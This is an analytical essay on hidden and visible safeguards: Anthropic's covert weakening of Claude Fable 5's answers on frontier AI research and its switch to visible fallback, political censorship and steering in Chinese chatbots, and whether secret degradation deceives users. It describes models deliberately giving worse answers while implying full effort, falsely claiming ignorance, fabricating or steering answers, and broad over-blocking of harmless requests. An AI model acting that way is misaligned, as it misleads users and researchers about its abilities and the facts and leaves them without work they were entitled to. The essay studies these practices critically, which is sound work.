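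Other objections would also apply to a visible restriction. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that the limits would affect people applying AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic described the limits more narrowly, as covering the infrastructure for building frontier models, but users could not check which requests the classifier covered. *Behold Mythos!* compares the policy to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build rival applications.

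Mowshowitz thinks a company can legitimately stop customers from using its product to build a competitor. He also notes that people who dislike Fable 5's restrictions can still use Opus 4.8 on the same terms as before. That option addresses the complaint about product rules better than it addresses Howard's complaint about power, because Opus 4.8 is the weaker model.

### The replacement

On 10 June, a day after the release, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. The next day it published a revised system card. The card's list of changes includes the reversal, but the body no longer contains the original description, which can still be read in quotations such as Willison's.

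Under the revised card, requests about frontier model development get the same treatment as the other restricted subjects. What happens after a classifier flags a request depends on how the user reaches the model:

| Route | What happens to a flagged request | What shows the change |
|---|---|---|
| Web, desktop and mobile apps | Opus 4.8 answers automatically | A notice names the model |
| API, by default | The system blocks the request | The response gives a reason, with a category that software can read |
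| API, if the developer opts in | A designated fallback model answers | The response data record the fallback |
| Some other Claude interfaces | The latest Opus model answers, and the developer can't change this | The system emits an event in the session |

The last two rows give programmers the record they need when a coding agent runs unattended. The API's default is stricter, but it lets the developer decide whether a weaker model's answer is acceptable.

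Few people had time to try the new arrangement. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that access to both models stopped on 12 June, after a US government export-control directive. Fable 5 returned in July.

### What visible fallback costs

Anthropic acknowledged from the start that it had favoured broad coverage over precision to release the model quickly. Mowshowitz, for example, triggered the safeguards when he tried to ask Fable 5 about its own system card. He found that Opus 4.8 handled the questions well, so the false alarm caused him little trouble.

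The loss in performance was larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks that a model does by typing commands. Anthropic ran each task five times, for 445 trials per model. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, about 93, a safeguard triggered and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. The table compares these scores with those on two sets of software repair tasks and a test of computer use.

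| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 with fallback | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |

On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 lost 3.7 of the 5.3 points by which Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8. So fallback in about a fifth of the trials cost it roughly 70% of the stronger model's advantage. A simple formula gives an idea of how the affected trials went:

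overall score = (1 − f) × score without fallback + f × score with fallback

Here f is the share of trials with a fallback, 0.209. If the trials without one averaged 88%, as Mythos 5's did, then the trials with one averaged about 70%, well below Opus 4.8's overall score of 82.7%. The flagged tasks may have been harder than average, or Opus 4.8 may have done worse when continuing work that another model had begun. Some of the gap could be chance, since the scores come from only 445 trials each.

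On the other three tests, Fable 5 scored within half a point of Mythos 5. A user who mostly repairs ordinary software might hardly notice the safeguards, but someone who works at the command line could lose much of the capability they paid for. Anthropic reported no separate Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form and documentation, because the cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of task.

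Users can weigh these drawbacks only because the fallback is visible. Anthropic could count the model switches and publish how often they happen, and customers can do the same for their own work. Nobody outside the company could have measured how often the hidden safeguard took effect.

### Damage to research and evaluations

Hidden weakening could have misled researchers in two ways, depending on whether they were using Fable 5 as an assistant or studying it.

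Suppose a researcher asks for help with a new way of spreading training over many computers. The weakened model suggests a plausible but inferior design, the experiment runs slowly, and the researcher concludes that the idea doesn't work. That error enters the research record, and repeating the experiment with the same assistant may reproduce it. If the system had refused or switched models, the researcher would have known to get advice elsewhere.

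For someone measuring what Fable 5 can do, the safeguard would have distorted the results directly. Suppose an outside evaluator sets 200 questions on AI engineering, and the unrestricted model would get 80% right. If the safeguard flags 120 of the questions and lowers the score on those to 50%, the evaluator sees:

(80 × 80% + 120 × 50%) / 200 = 62%

If the weakening were hidden, the evaluator would publish 62% as the model's ability. With a visible block or fallback, they would know which 120 questions were affected, and could report the other 80 separately or ask Anthropic for unrestricted access.

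Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% is for all traffic. The share would be much higher in an evaluation of AI engineering, which consists largely of the requests that the safeguard was designed to catch. The resulting error would be dangerous because a hidden safeguard would lead governments and independent testers to underestimate how much the model can speed up AI research, the ability that worried Anthropic. Anthropic could still test the model without the safeguard, so it would know more about the risk than anyone checking its claims.

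The safeguard could also have made a misaligned model harder to catch. In its assessment of alignment risk, Anthropic considers whether a Claude model might undermine research at other AI developers on its own initiative. Mowshowitz notes the tension between this concern and a policy of making Claude less useful to those developers. If one of them had caught Fable 5 giving bad advice about training, it could not easily have told whether the model was sabotaging the work or the safeguard was weakening its answers. When Anthropic revised the card, it removed a footnote on the alignment of models under the hidden safeguard as no longer relevant.

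Visible fallback can also confuse people who look only at the overall results. When Fable 5 returned in July, many users were convinced it had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking company took only a day to find that the weights had not changed, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The blog calls this handover quiet, although Anthropic had promised notices, so some users had either missed the notices or not connected them with the drop in quality. The company could still trace the problem because a different model was answering.

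### Reasoning failures and apparent distress

Hidden weakening also had unintended effects on the model. Early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what Anthropic calls apparent distress. Anthropic compares the behaviour to "answer thrashing", in which a model keeps switching between answers. It then monitored later versions for outward signs of distress and used probes, small programs that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. The released version did not increase apparent distress compared with the model without the safeguard.

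The reasoning failures are a practical problem whether or not a model can suffer. A method meant to produce a slightly worse answer may disrupt the model's reasoning in ways the developer did not intend, and a user would see only that the assistant had become strangely unreliable. Anthropic seems to have fixed the worst of this before release, but it had the advantage of knowing when the safeguard was on.

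During development, Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them about it. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic reports that it had resolved the central ones by release. Mythos 5 preferred the later, visible fallback, though it had some concerns about that too. It is hard to know how much weight to give this preference, because training shapes what a model says about itself, and Mythos 5 repeatedly asked its interviewers to check its statements against evidence of its internal states.

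### Later versions

Anthropic has since reduced some of the false alarms while keeping the safeguards visible. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published on 7 August 2026, reports that a new classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing across the company's products.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, including many that were almost certainly harmless. It describes the harmless ones as a safety margin around the dangerous material. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. To narrow the margin, the company later consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on new data prepared from those rules. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now mostly reach Fable 5.

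Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by August was Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. It checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but did not publish the share it missed. The update shows that a company can make a visible safeguard much less intrusive within two months, but without that figure, readers can't tell how much protection the company gave up, if any.

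Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. In its system card, Anthropic reports that the safeguards raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but that it set a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the new model was more capable in that field. The safeguards now allow all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. paddo reports that the safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's Terminal-Bench score by 5.1 points, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. This time Anthropic put the public and restricted versions in the same table and explained the gap in a footnote. The 5.1-point drop isn't directly comparable with the 3.7 points for Fable 5, since Anthropic had moved to a newer version of the benchmark.

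The same card also reports how the whole system behaves once another model takes over, which a benchmark score would miss. With the safeguards on, Anthropic ran about 720 investigations of Fable 5.1, in which another model tested the system, usually over many simulated conversations. Flagged cybersecurity requests went to Opus 4.8, and those about biology or AI research went to Opus 5. The system did slightly worse on several measures of alignment than it would have without fallback, because the substitute was sometimes the less aligned model. Anthropic points out that the substitute is also less able to help with anything harmful. But paddo notes that when Anthropic tested attacks on the system, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. A notice that names the model is therefore useful for security as well as honesty, because a developer can see when a more easily attacked model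 has taken over.

Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reads the system card as describing one model with two sets of safeguards, which differ mainly on biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations that need the restricted abilities can apply for Mythos through verification programmes for the life sciences and for cybersecurity. Neither programme is aimed at the AI developers whose answers Anthropic originally weakened.

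## Chinese chatbots: refusal, evasion and false answers on politics

Anthropic decided for itself which subjects to restrict in Fable 5 and what users would get instead. Companies offering public chatbots in China have less freedom on politics, because official standards describe which questions a service should refuse, which it should answer, and how often it may get either wrong.

### What the Chinese rules require

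China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the country's internet regulator before launch. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* counts 611 registered services by November 2025.

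*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, turned these principles into tests. Under it, companies are to write at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The first set covers 17 risks, from inciting subversion to discriminating by occupation. The second covers China's system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health.

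The company then draws at least 300 questions at random from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions from the first bank and no more than 5% of those from the second.

The successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), is a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025 that has been in force since 1 November 2025. It keeps the same question banks and rates but puts them in an appendix marked "for reference". The general rule, in the main text, is to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal or "unhealthy" content, and to answer all others. Tech Jacks Solutions lists the standard as recommended, not mandatory, but it may carry more weight than that suggests because, according to its introduction, it supports the registration process.

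A separate test requires at least 90% of sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks, one of which is harming the national image. A model therefore has to answer most questions about Chinese history without making China look bad. Neither standard calls for false answers, and both call for companies to reduce errors. But a model can pass both tests by leaving out the embarrassing part of an accurate answer.

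The standards' transparency rules call for companies to disclose the general "limitations of the service", but the standards don't require any notice when a model withholds a particular answer.

### Refusals, short answers and false ones

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) compared how Chinese and foreign models answer questions about Chinese politics. They put 145 questions to nine models, four of them Chinese. The questions came from events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Pan and Xu asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

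When Pan and Xu asked political questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The foreign models, versions of GPT and Llama, refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even excluding refusals.

The researchers counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses failed this test, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. BaiChuan, which refused most often, had one of the lowest rates among the Chinese models, at about 8%. Counting only refusals would have made BaiChuan look by far the worst of the four and hidden DeepSeek's larger problem with accuracy.

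The inaccurate answers followed three patterns:

- **Refutation** disputes the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China described him as one.
- **Avoidance** leaves out the main point. An answer about internet censorship said that the government manages the internet lawfully to create a "clean space", and did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites.
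- **Fabrication** supplies something false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

A wrong answer may come from ignorance instead of censorship. The description of Liu resembles the made-up biographies that TOFU's reference models produced for authors who weren't in their training data. Decades of censorship have also removed a lot of political material from the Chinese text used to train models. Pan and Xu tested this explanation by repeating the questions in English. Every model refused somewhat less often, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The gap between the two groups mostly closed on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of skill or data is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

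Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that regulation caused the gap. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the Interim Measures took effect, but its academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate. The evidence is also getting old, since they wrote the questions in June 2023 and seven of the nine models date from that year.

### Which patterns are general

Models from other countries also refuse political questions and omit important information. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) studied 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel. They prompted each model with "Tell me about" and the name of a political figure, repeating this for 2,371 figures in each of the six official UN languages the model supported. They call any refusal hard censorship and the omission of something important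 soft censorship. They use "censorship" loosely because an outsider usually can't tell whether an omission was deliberate.

Only 3.3% of the 156,486 responses were refusals, far fewer than in Pan and Xu's study, partly because most of the people asked about were not sensitive figures. The refusals often concerned people from the developer's own country. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more often about Chinese figures than about others, and the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about Russians. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, had the highest refusal rate of the Western models and refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries.

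Omission without refusal followed a different pattern, with Anthropic's Claude, YandexGPT and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan tending to leave out the most. Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out important facts about them, so a test that counted only refusals would have made it look fairly open. All three models also wrote shorter answers than most, which could explain some of the omissions.

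Chinese chatbots are therefore not the only ones that tend to avoid their own country's politics. Pan and Xu's results suggest that Chinese models differ from others in how often they refuse sensitive questions, and Chinese companies also work under official targets for refusal.

### Inside the weights or outside the model

The form of a refusal suggests where the restriction is. Noels and colleagues attribute error messages, and identical replies to many different questions, to a filter outside the model, and refusals in varied wording to the model's training. DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors, while GigaChat and YandexGPT often gave stock replies. For example, when asked about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT replied that many websites had information on the topic and linked to a search engine.

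A reply that starts to appear and then vanishes is a clearer sign of an outside filter, because a language model can only add tokens and can't delete text already on the screen. Pan and Xu saw a more drastic version in Ernie Bot. Some questions led to a suggestion to change the subject and start again, and then the whole earlier conversation disappeared from the user's history. The user can tell that something happened but no longer has a record of it.

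Several findings suggest that hosted services add their own filters. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of questions about Taiwan, found that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned server errors on sensitive prompts, as if something had intercepted them before they reached the model. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, found the same kind of problem in ordinary business use. Models from Chinese companies refused 18 of 23,736 questions about company reports, and no other model refused any. The triggers included passages in the reports that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Hong Kong protests. Whether a question got through depended as much on the access route as on the model.

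Running a Chinese model on one's own computer avoids the company's filter but not the effects of training. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download, but which still refuses political questions or repeats the party line. Independent groups have altered the weights so that the model answers, which is further evidence that training suppressed the knowledge without removing it. With a closed model, outsiders can't tell how much of the behavior comes from the weights and how much from the filter.

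The training can also affect people who don't know they are using a Chinese model. Pan and Xu mention concerns about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Qwen. A company that builds on such a model may pass on restrictions it did not choose or notice.

### Models that deny facts they hold

Several 2026 studies examined whether Chinese models have the correct information when they give false answers. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on 12 censored topics, ten times each. They checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts from a model without these restrictions. Qwen3 usually made false statements about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, but it sometimes answered correctly, so it evidently has the information.

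One of the two models mentioned 26% of the facts across its ten ordinary answers, but 73% after the researchers changed it in a way that gave it no information about the censored topics. The extra facts must therefore already have been in its weights. The Qwen models were also almost as good as an uncensored model at judging whether their own earlier answers were false. However, the researchers chose the questions that Qwen3 had answered worst in an earlier round, so the results don't show how often it makes false statements in ordinary use.

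In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) studied what models do once they recognise a sensitive subject. Human reviewers read four models' answers to political questions in Chinese, 32 from each. They labelled 94% of Qwen2.5's answers and 78% of those from a small DeepSeek model as propaganda. GLM-4, also Chinese, was accurate 88% of the time and refused the other 12%, so Chinese developers evidently don't all replace restricted answers with the same thing. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini mostly evaded the questions.

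Frank also compared generations of Qwen on 16 questions in Chinese. Another model scored the answers for steering on a scale from 1 (a neutral account) to 5 (government talking points that deny established facts).

| Model | Release | Refusals | Average steering score of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
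| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

On comparable questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shootings at Kent State University, the models scored about 1. Frank concludes that steering has replaced refusal in this family. The figures support a weaker claim, because steering was already high in 2024, refusals rose before they fell, and the scoring model labelled two of Qwen3.5's sixteen answers as something like refusals. But the figures do show that a model can pass a test for refusals while giving the official line every time.

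Small samples can give very misleading estimates of political censorship. Frank measured how much more often 46 models censored questions about China than matching questions about the West. The difference for Moonshot's Kimi K2 fell from 88 percentage points with eight questions of each kind to 9 with 32. Of the 38 models with usable results in the larger test, 29 showed little or no difference. The four with the largest differences were Baidu's ERNIE, Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Meituan and, unexpectedly, Amazon's Nova.

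Researchers who study deception have begun to treat false political answers as a form of deception. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of methods for detecting sabotage and deception, uses a judging model to classify replies to questions about China as truthful, deceptive or refused, then excludes the refusals from its data.

### Detecting a restriction by comparison

Someone who sees only one answer can recognise a refusal but may not be able to tell that the chatbot left something out. Researchers therefore compare answers, much as they compare two versions of a model to detect unlearning. The result of each comparison could also have another explanation.

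| Comparison | Sign of a restriction | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The same question in two languages | A full answer in English, a refusal in Chinese | The model learned from different text in each language |
| Similar events in two countries | A neutral account of Kent State, the official line on Tiananmen | The training text covered one event better |
| Several models | One model omits what most others mention | It writes shorter answers, or the others share a bias |
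| Downloaded weights and the hosted service | Only the hosted service blocks the question | The company hosts a different version |
| The model's visible reasoning and its final answer | A fact appears in the reasoning but not in the answer | The model treated the fact as irrelevant |

Frank found that GLM-Z1 gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused questions on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong, even though it plainly had the information.

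A difference in tone between languages is weaker evidence that a developer has restricted a model. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in Nature, found that commercial models answer more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov's Fortune article about the study, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026), names two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus. The study links the effect to state-controlled media in the training text, so a government can influence a model's answers without the developer restricting anything.

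*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the last comparison in the table, between DeepSeek's written reasoning and its final answers, to find what the model left out or overemphasised. The comparison is useful because both texts come from the same model on the same occasion, but it works only if the developer shows users the reasoning.

Omission is harder to measure than refusal because someone first has to decide what the answer should have contained. Noels and colleagues used agreement between models, counting a crime's absence from an answer as an omission if at least 80% of the models that described the politician mentioned it. If all 14 models describe a general and 12 of them (86%) mention a massacre, the other two count as omitting it. If only 11 (79%) mention it, or if none do, the method records no omissions.

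The method is weakest for figures born in China, the cases where censorship matters most. The models reached this level of agreement about crimes for only 9 of the 57. Because most of the models were Western, the method may also count a non-Western model's different emphasis as an omission. The judging model can miscount refusals too. It labelled one Gemini reply a refusal when Gemini had only pointed out that there were two famous people named Michael Collins.

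Ordinary users rarely make any of these comparisons. Pan and Xu point out that people who already know about a subject may ask a sensitive question just to test the chatbot, and learn little from its answer. Someone who asks to learn about the subject has nothing to compare the answer with.

### What people do when they notice

The best evidence on how people react to noticeable censorship comes from social media. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) reports that after China blocked Instagram in September 2014, millions of its users got virtual private networks (VPNs), which get around the block by routing a connection through another country. By 30 September, VPNs made up four of the 50 most popular free apps in China, according to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*.

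A VPN that restores access to Instagram also opens every other blocked site. The new VPN users joined Twitter and Facebook, read blocked political pages on Wikipedia and began to discuss the protests in Hong Kong, although many had shown no earlier interest in politics. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. Instagram's users mainly wanted their photographs back and came across the politics by accident, so the effect, unlike the Streisand effect, doesn't depend on curiosity about what was hidden.

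Hobbs and Roberts expect censorship to backfire when it is sudden and blunt, and when people have no easy replacement for what they lost. They don't argue that it usually does. They cite earlier work by Roberts showing that even a little extra effort puts many people off looking for information, particularly when they don't notice the censorship. A crisis can also motivate people to get around censorship. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*, found that the pandemic led more people in China to do so, which exposed them to sensitive material unrelated to the virus.

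The closest parallel for chatbots is a government blocking an entire popular service, as China began doing with ChatGPT in February 2023. People who already relied on ChatGPT had a similar reason to get a VPN. A chatbot that refuses one question about Tiananmen gives its users much less reason to get one, because they can still use it for homework and recipes.

After a refusal, a user in a country with open internet access can look elsewhere in seconds, and a user who installs a second chatbot to get the answer can then use it for other questions too. In China, most of the alternatives are registered services under the same rules, so the user would need a VPN to get a different kind of answer. Nobody seems to have measured how often users in either situation look elsewhere.

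A smooth, steered answer gives users no reason to look for a VPN. The American participants in Zheng and colleagues' study were more satisfied with vague answers than with open refusals, and Chinese users may react similarly to an answer that leaves out the politics. The 5% limit on refusals, whatever its purpose, therefore also makes censorship less conspicuous. A company that meets the limit by giving the official line avoids the kind of visible block that led Instagram's users to look for a VPN.

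## When a replacement deceives

A chatbot can describe the monuments and parades of Tiananmen Square accurately and still mislead someone who asked for its story. OpenAI (2025) gives nearly that answer as an example of what a model should not do in an earlier version of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. The original safeguard in Claude Fable 5 is a harder case because its answers could be true and on topic, and differ from normal ones only in being worse.

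The argument that this kind of hidden weakening deceives people has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When a chatbot gives a reply as an ordinary answer, it implies that the reply is a normal attempt at the question.
2. Hidden weakening makes that implication false.
3. The developer intends the user not to notice.
4. So the developer deceives the user, even if every sentence in the reply is true.

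### The implied normal attempt

The argument depends on something the reply never states. People can deceive each other in this way too, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. On the traditional definition, Mary hasn't lied, because she believes what she said, but she has tried to mislead John, who will take her reply as a "no". The philosopher Paul Faulkner, however, thinks a false implication can be a lie if it is so clear that the speaker has in effect told the listener the thing implied.

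A weakened answer falsely implies that the model made its full effort, although it is not obvious that replies imply anything about effort. The philosopher Charles Fried holds that anyone who asserts something implicitly promises that it is true, but that promise covers only the content. How people use the answers is better evidence that replies also imply something about effort. A programmer who gets a poor design from a very capable model will reasonably conclude that a better one is hard to find, and the company knows that its customers reason this way.

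Anthropic seems to accept the point. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude not to engage in "deceptively sandbagging", which means deliberately giving a lower-quality response "while implying that this is the best it can do".

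A normal attempt is better understood as the effort the service would give any comparable request on the same settings. "The best it can do" is probably too strong, because companies limit effort all the time. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 because users preferred faster replies, and accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting as well. Some answers may have got worse, but OpenAI hadn't singled out anyone's question. Even users who know that chatbots take shortcuts don't expect a company to make one answer worse because of its subject.

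### The intention that nobody notices

When a developer secretly weakens a chatbot's answers, the implication that the chatbot tried its best is false by definition, but the developer's intention is less clear. The developer may want users not to notice the weakening without wanting them to believe something false. A user who never wonders how hard the chatbot tried may have no belief about it at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as disputed whether deception must aim to create false beliefs or whether keeping people from true ones can be enough.

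A user who suspected that the system had weakened an answer would reword the question or ask it elsewhere, and the safeguard would fail. The developer therefore needs the user to rely on the answer as if it were a normal one, whether or not the user ever states that assumption.

Intention also separates deception from damage. An unlearning method may accidentally spoil a model's answers about chemistry and leave users with the same false impression, but its developer has been careless rather than deceptive. A developer who discovers the damage and keeps quiet so that customers won't find out is much closer to deceiving them.

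### Harder cases

Suppose the company really has removed Hanne Driessen's home town from its model. "I don't know" is then true, and nobody is hiding a better answer. If the model names Antwerp instead, it hasn't lied by the traditional definition, because it has no contrary belief. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin thinks a person also lies by asserting something without qualification when they have no idea whether it is true. If the company trained the model to give plausible inventions so that nobody would notice the gap, it meant users to believe something false. If it deleted the fact and never checked what the model answered instead, it was negligent.

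"I don't know" is plainly false when the model has the home town and has been told to hide it. A model may not have the kind of beliefs that lying requires, but this doesn't excuse the company. The Stanford entry notes that people can lie to each other through machines, for example by entering false answers at a cash machine. A company that has its chatbot claim ignorance does much the same to its customers.

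"I can't" is often harmless where "I won't" would be more accurate. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a servant tells an unwelcome visitor, "Madam is not at home." He isn't lying if he only wants the visitor to understand that it is an inconvenient time. "I can't help with that" usually works the same way. In one of OpenAI's sample replies, an assistant instructed to use metric units begins "I can't answer in miles", though it could easily convert the figure. The phrase misleads when the user may take it literally. Someone told "I can't open this file" might spend an hour converting it to another format, when the real obstacle is a rule about its contents. Companies have some incentive to say "can't" when they mean "won't", because the Chatbot Arena users in Pasch's study were more forgiving of technical refusals than of ethical ones.

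Whether an unmarked partial answer deceives depends largely on whether the user can see the gap. Someone who asks for Driessen's novels and home town, and gets only the novels, knows that the home town is missing. The teacher who asks for the dangers of household chemicals can't see that one is missing, and a list of dangers implies that it is reasonably complete. OpenAI's 2025 rules call it "lying by omission" to deliberately withhold something that would materially change the user's understanding. The traditional definition of lying requires a statement, so it excludes omissions. This disagreement is mostly about the word "lying". The omission can still mislead the teacher, and *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* would count it as a deception.

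A generic picture isn't a statement either, since it represents things by resemblance rather than convention. It can still give people false beliefs, as when someone who has never seen an English springer accepts a picture of a Clumber spaniel as one. Researchers chose close relatives like this to protect the rest of the model, not to fool anyone, so the premise about intention is false in their case. A company is harder to excuse if it sells the service, knows that customers will mistake one breed for the other, and could prevent this with a caption.

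### An honest model in a dishonest system

Sometimes the model cannot know that its answer is worse. If software outside the model adds a steering vector to its internal activity, the model processes the altered activity as it would any other. If a user then asks "Is that your best answer?", the model may give a false "yes" without being dishonest.

A model can read a hidden instruction in its prompt, so a model that follows Anthropic's constitution would have a reason to tell the user that it was holding back. An operator (whoever runs the system the user is talking to) that wants secrecy has to overcome this tendency or choose a technique that the model can't detect.

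The honesty of the model and the honesty of the operator are therefore separate matters, and either can fail without the other:

| Case | Model | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| The home town is gone, and the model says "I don't know" | Honest | Honest, if it describes the removal accurately |
| The model has the home town but follows an order to claim ignorance | Says something false | Deceives the user |
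| A steering vector weakens the answer without notice | Honest, as far as it can tell | Deceives the user |
| The model hides an omission that the operator's rules require it to mention | Misleads the user | Honest, but responsible for fixing the fault |

Most honesty tests examine only the model. An evaluator who tested Claude with the hidden safeguard off could find it perfectly honest, while its answers still misled customers who used it with the safeguard on.

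### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A false "I don't know" violates that standard. An August update had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

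In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new Model Spec with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. But he discusses some changes under the heading "Do Not Lie", so OpenAI may have altered parts of its unusually specific 2025 rules on honesty.

Those rules rank a good answer as the best outcome, followed by a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie and, worst of all, revealing confidential information. Suppose a model has instructions never to use the word "delve", and a user asks whether the instructions include that word. The model should say that it can't help with that rather than answer "no", because refusing is better than lying.

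Anthropic also prefers an open refusal. Its constitution asks Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector", meaning Claude may keep its reasons to itself but should be open about not helping. OpenAI's 2025 rules are similar. If an instruction changes a reply in a way that would mislead the user, the model should mention the conflict in broad terms. For example, giving the distance to the sun in kilometres without comment counts as misleading if the user asked for miles.

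But OpenAI allowed more exceptions. The model didn't have to mention a conflict if the instruction was explicitly confidential, and a developer could override the rule against lying. In one example, a company built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and told it to deny knowing this. OpenAI approved the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred," but warned that a developer who misleads people may be breaking its usage policies. This reasonably makes the developer responsible, but it also means users can't rely on what such a bot tells them about itself.

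Anthropic and OpenAI differ most on deliberately weaker answers. Anthropic explicitly says Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. OpenAI's 2025 rules prohibit covert goals that affect a reply unless there is disclosure and consent "at the relevant authority level", which can be the developer's level instead of the user's. Under that wording, a business could apparently order its assistant to hold back without telling customers.

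Yet less than five months after publishing the constitution, Anthropic hid a safeguard that weakened Claude's answers. The constitution is mainly about Claude's conduct, and Anthropic could say that its software, not Claude, made the answers worse. But the effect on users was still the one Claude is supposed to avoid. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes one of Anthropic's reasons for honesty, which is that people must be able to trust what AIs tell them "both about themselves and about the world". They can't do that if the company secretly changes what the AI is able to tell them.

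### Disclosure in a public document

Anthropic might reply that it hid nothing, since it described the safeguard in the Fable 5 system card. The argument that the replacement deceives would mostly fail for a customer who had read that passage, because they would no longer assume that every answer about training large models was a normal attempt. But few people read a 319-page document before asking a question, and Anthropic can hardly have expected most customers to.

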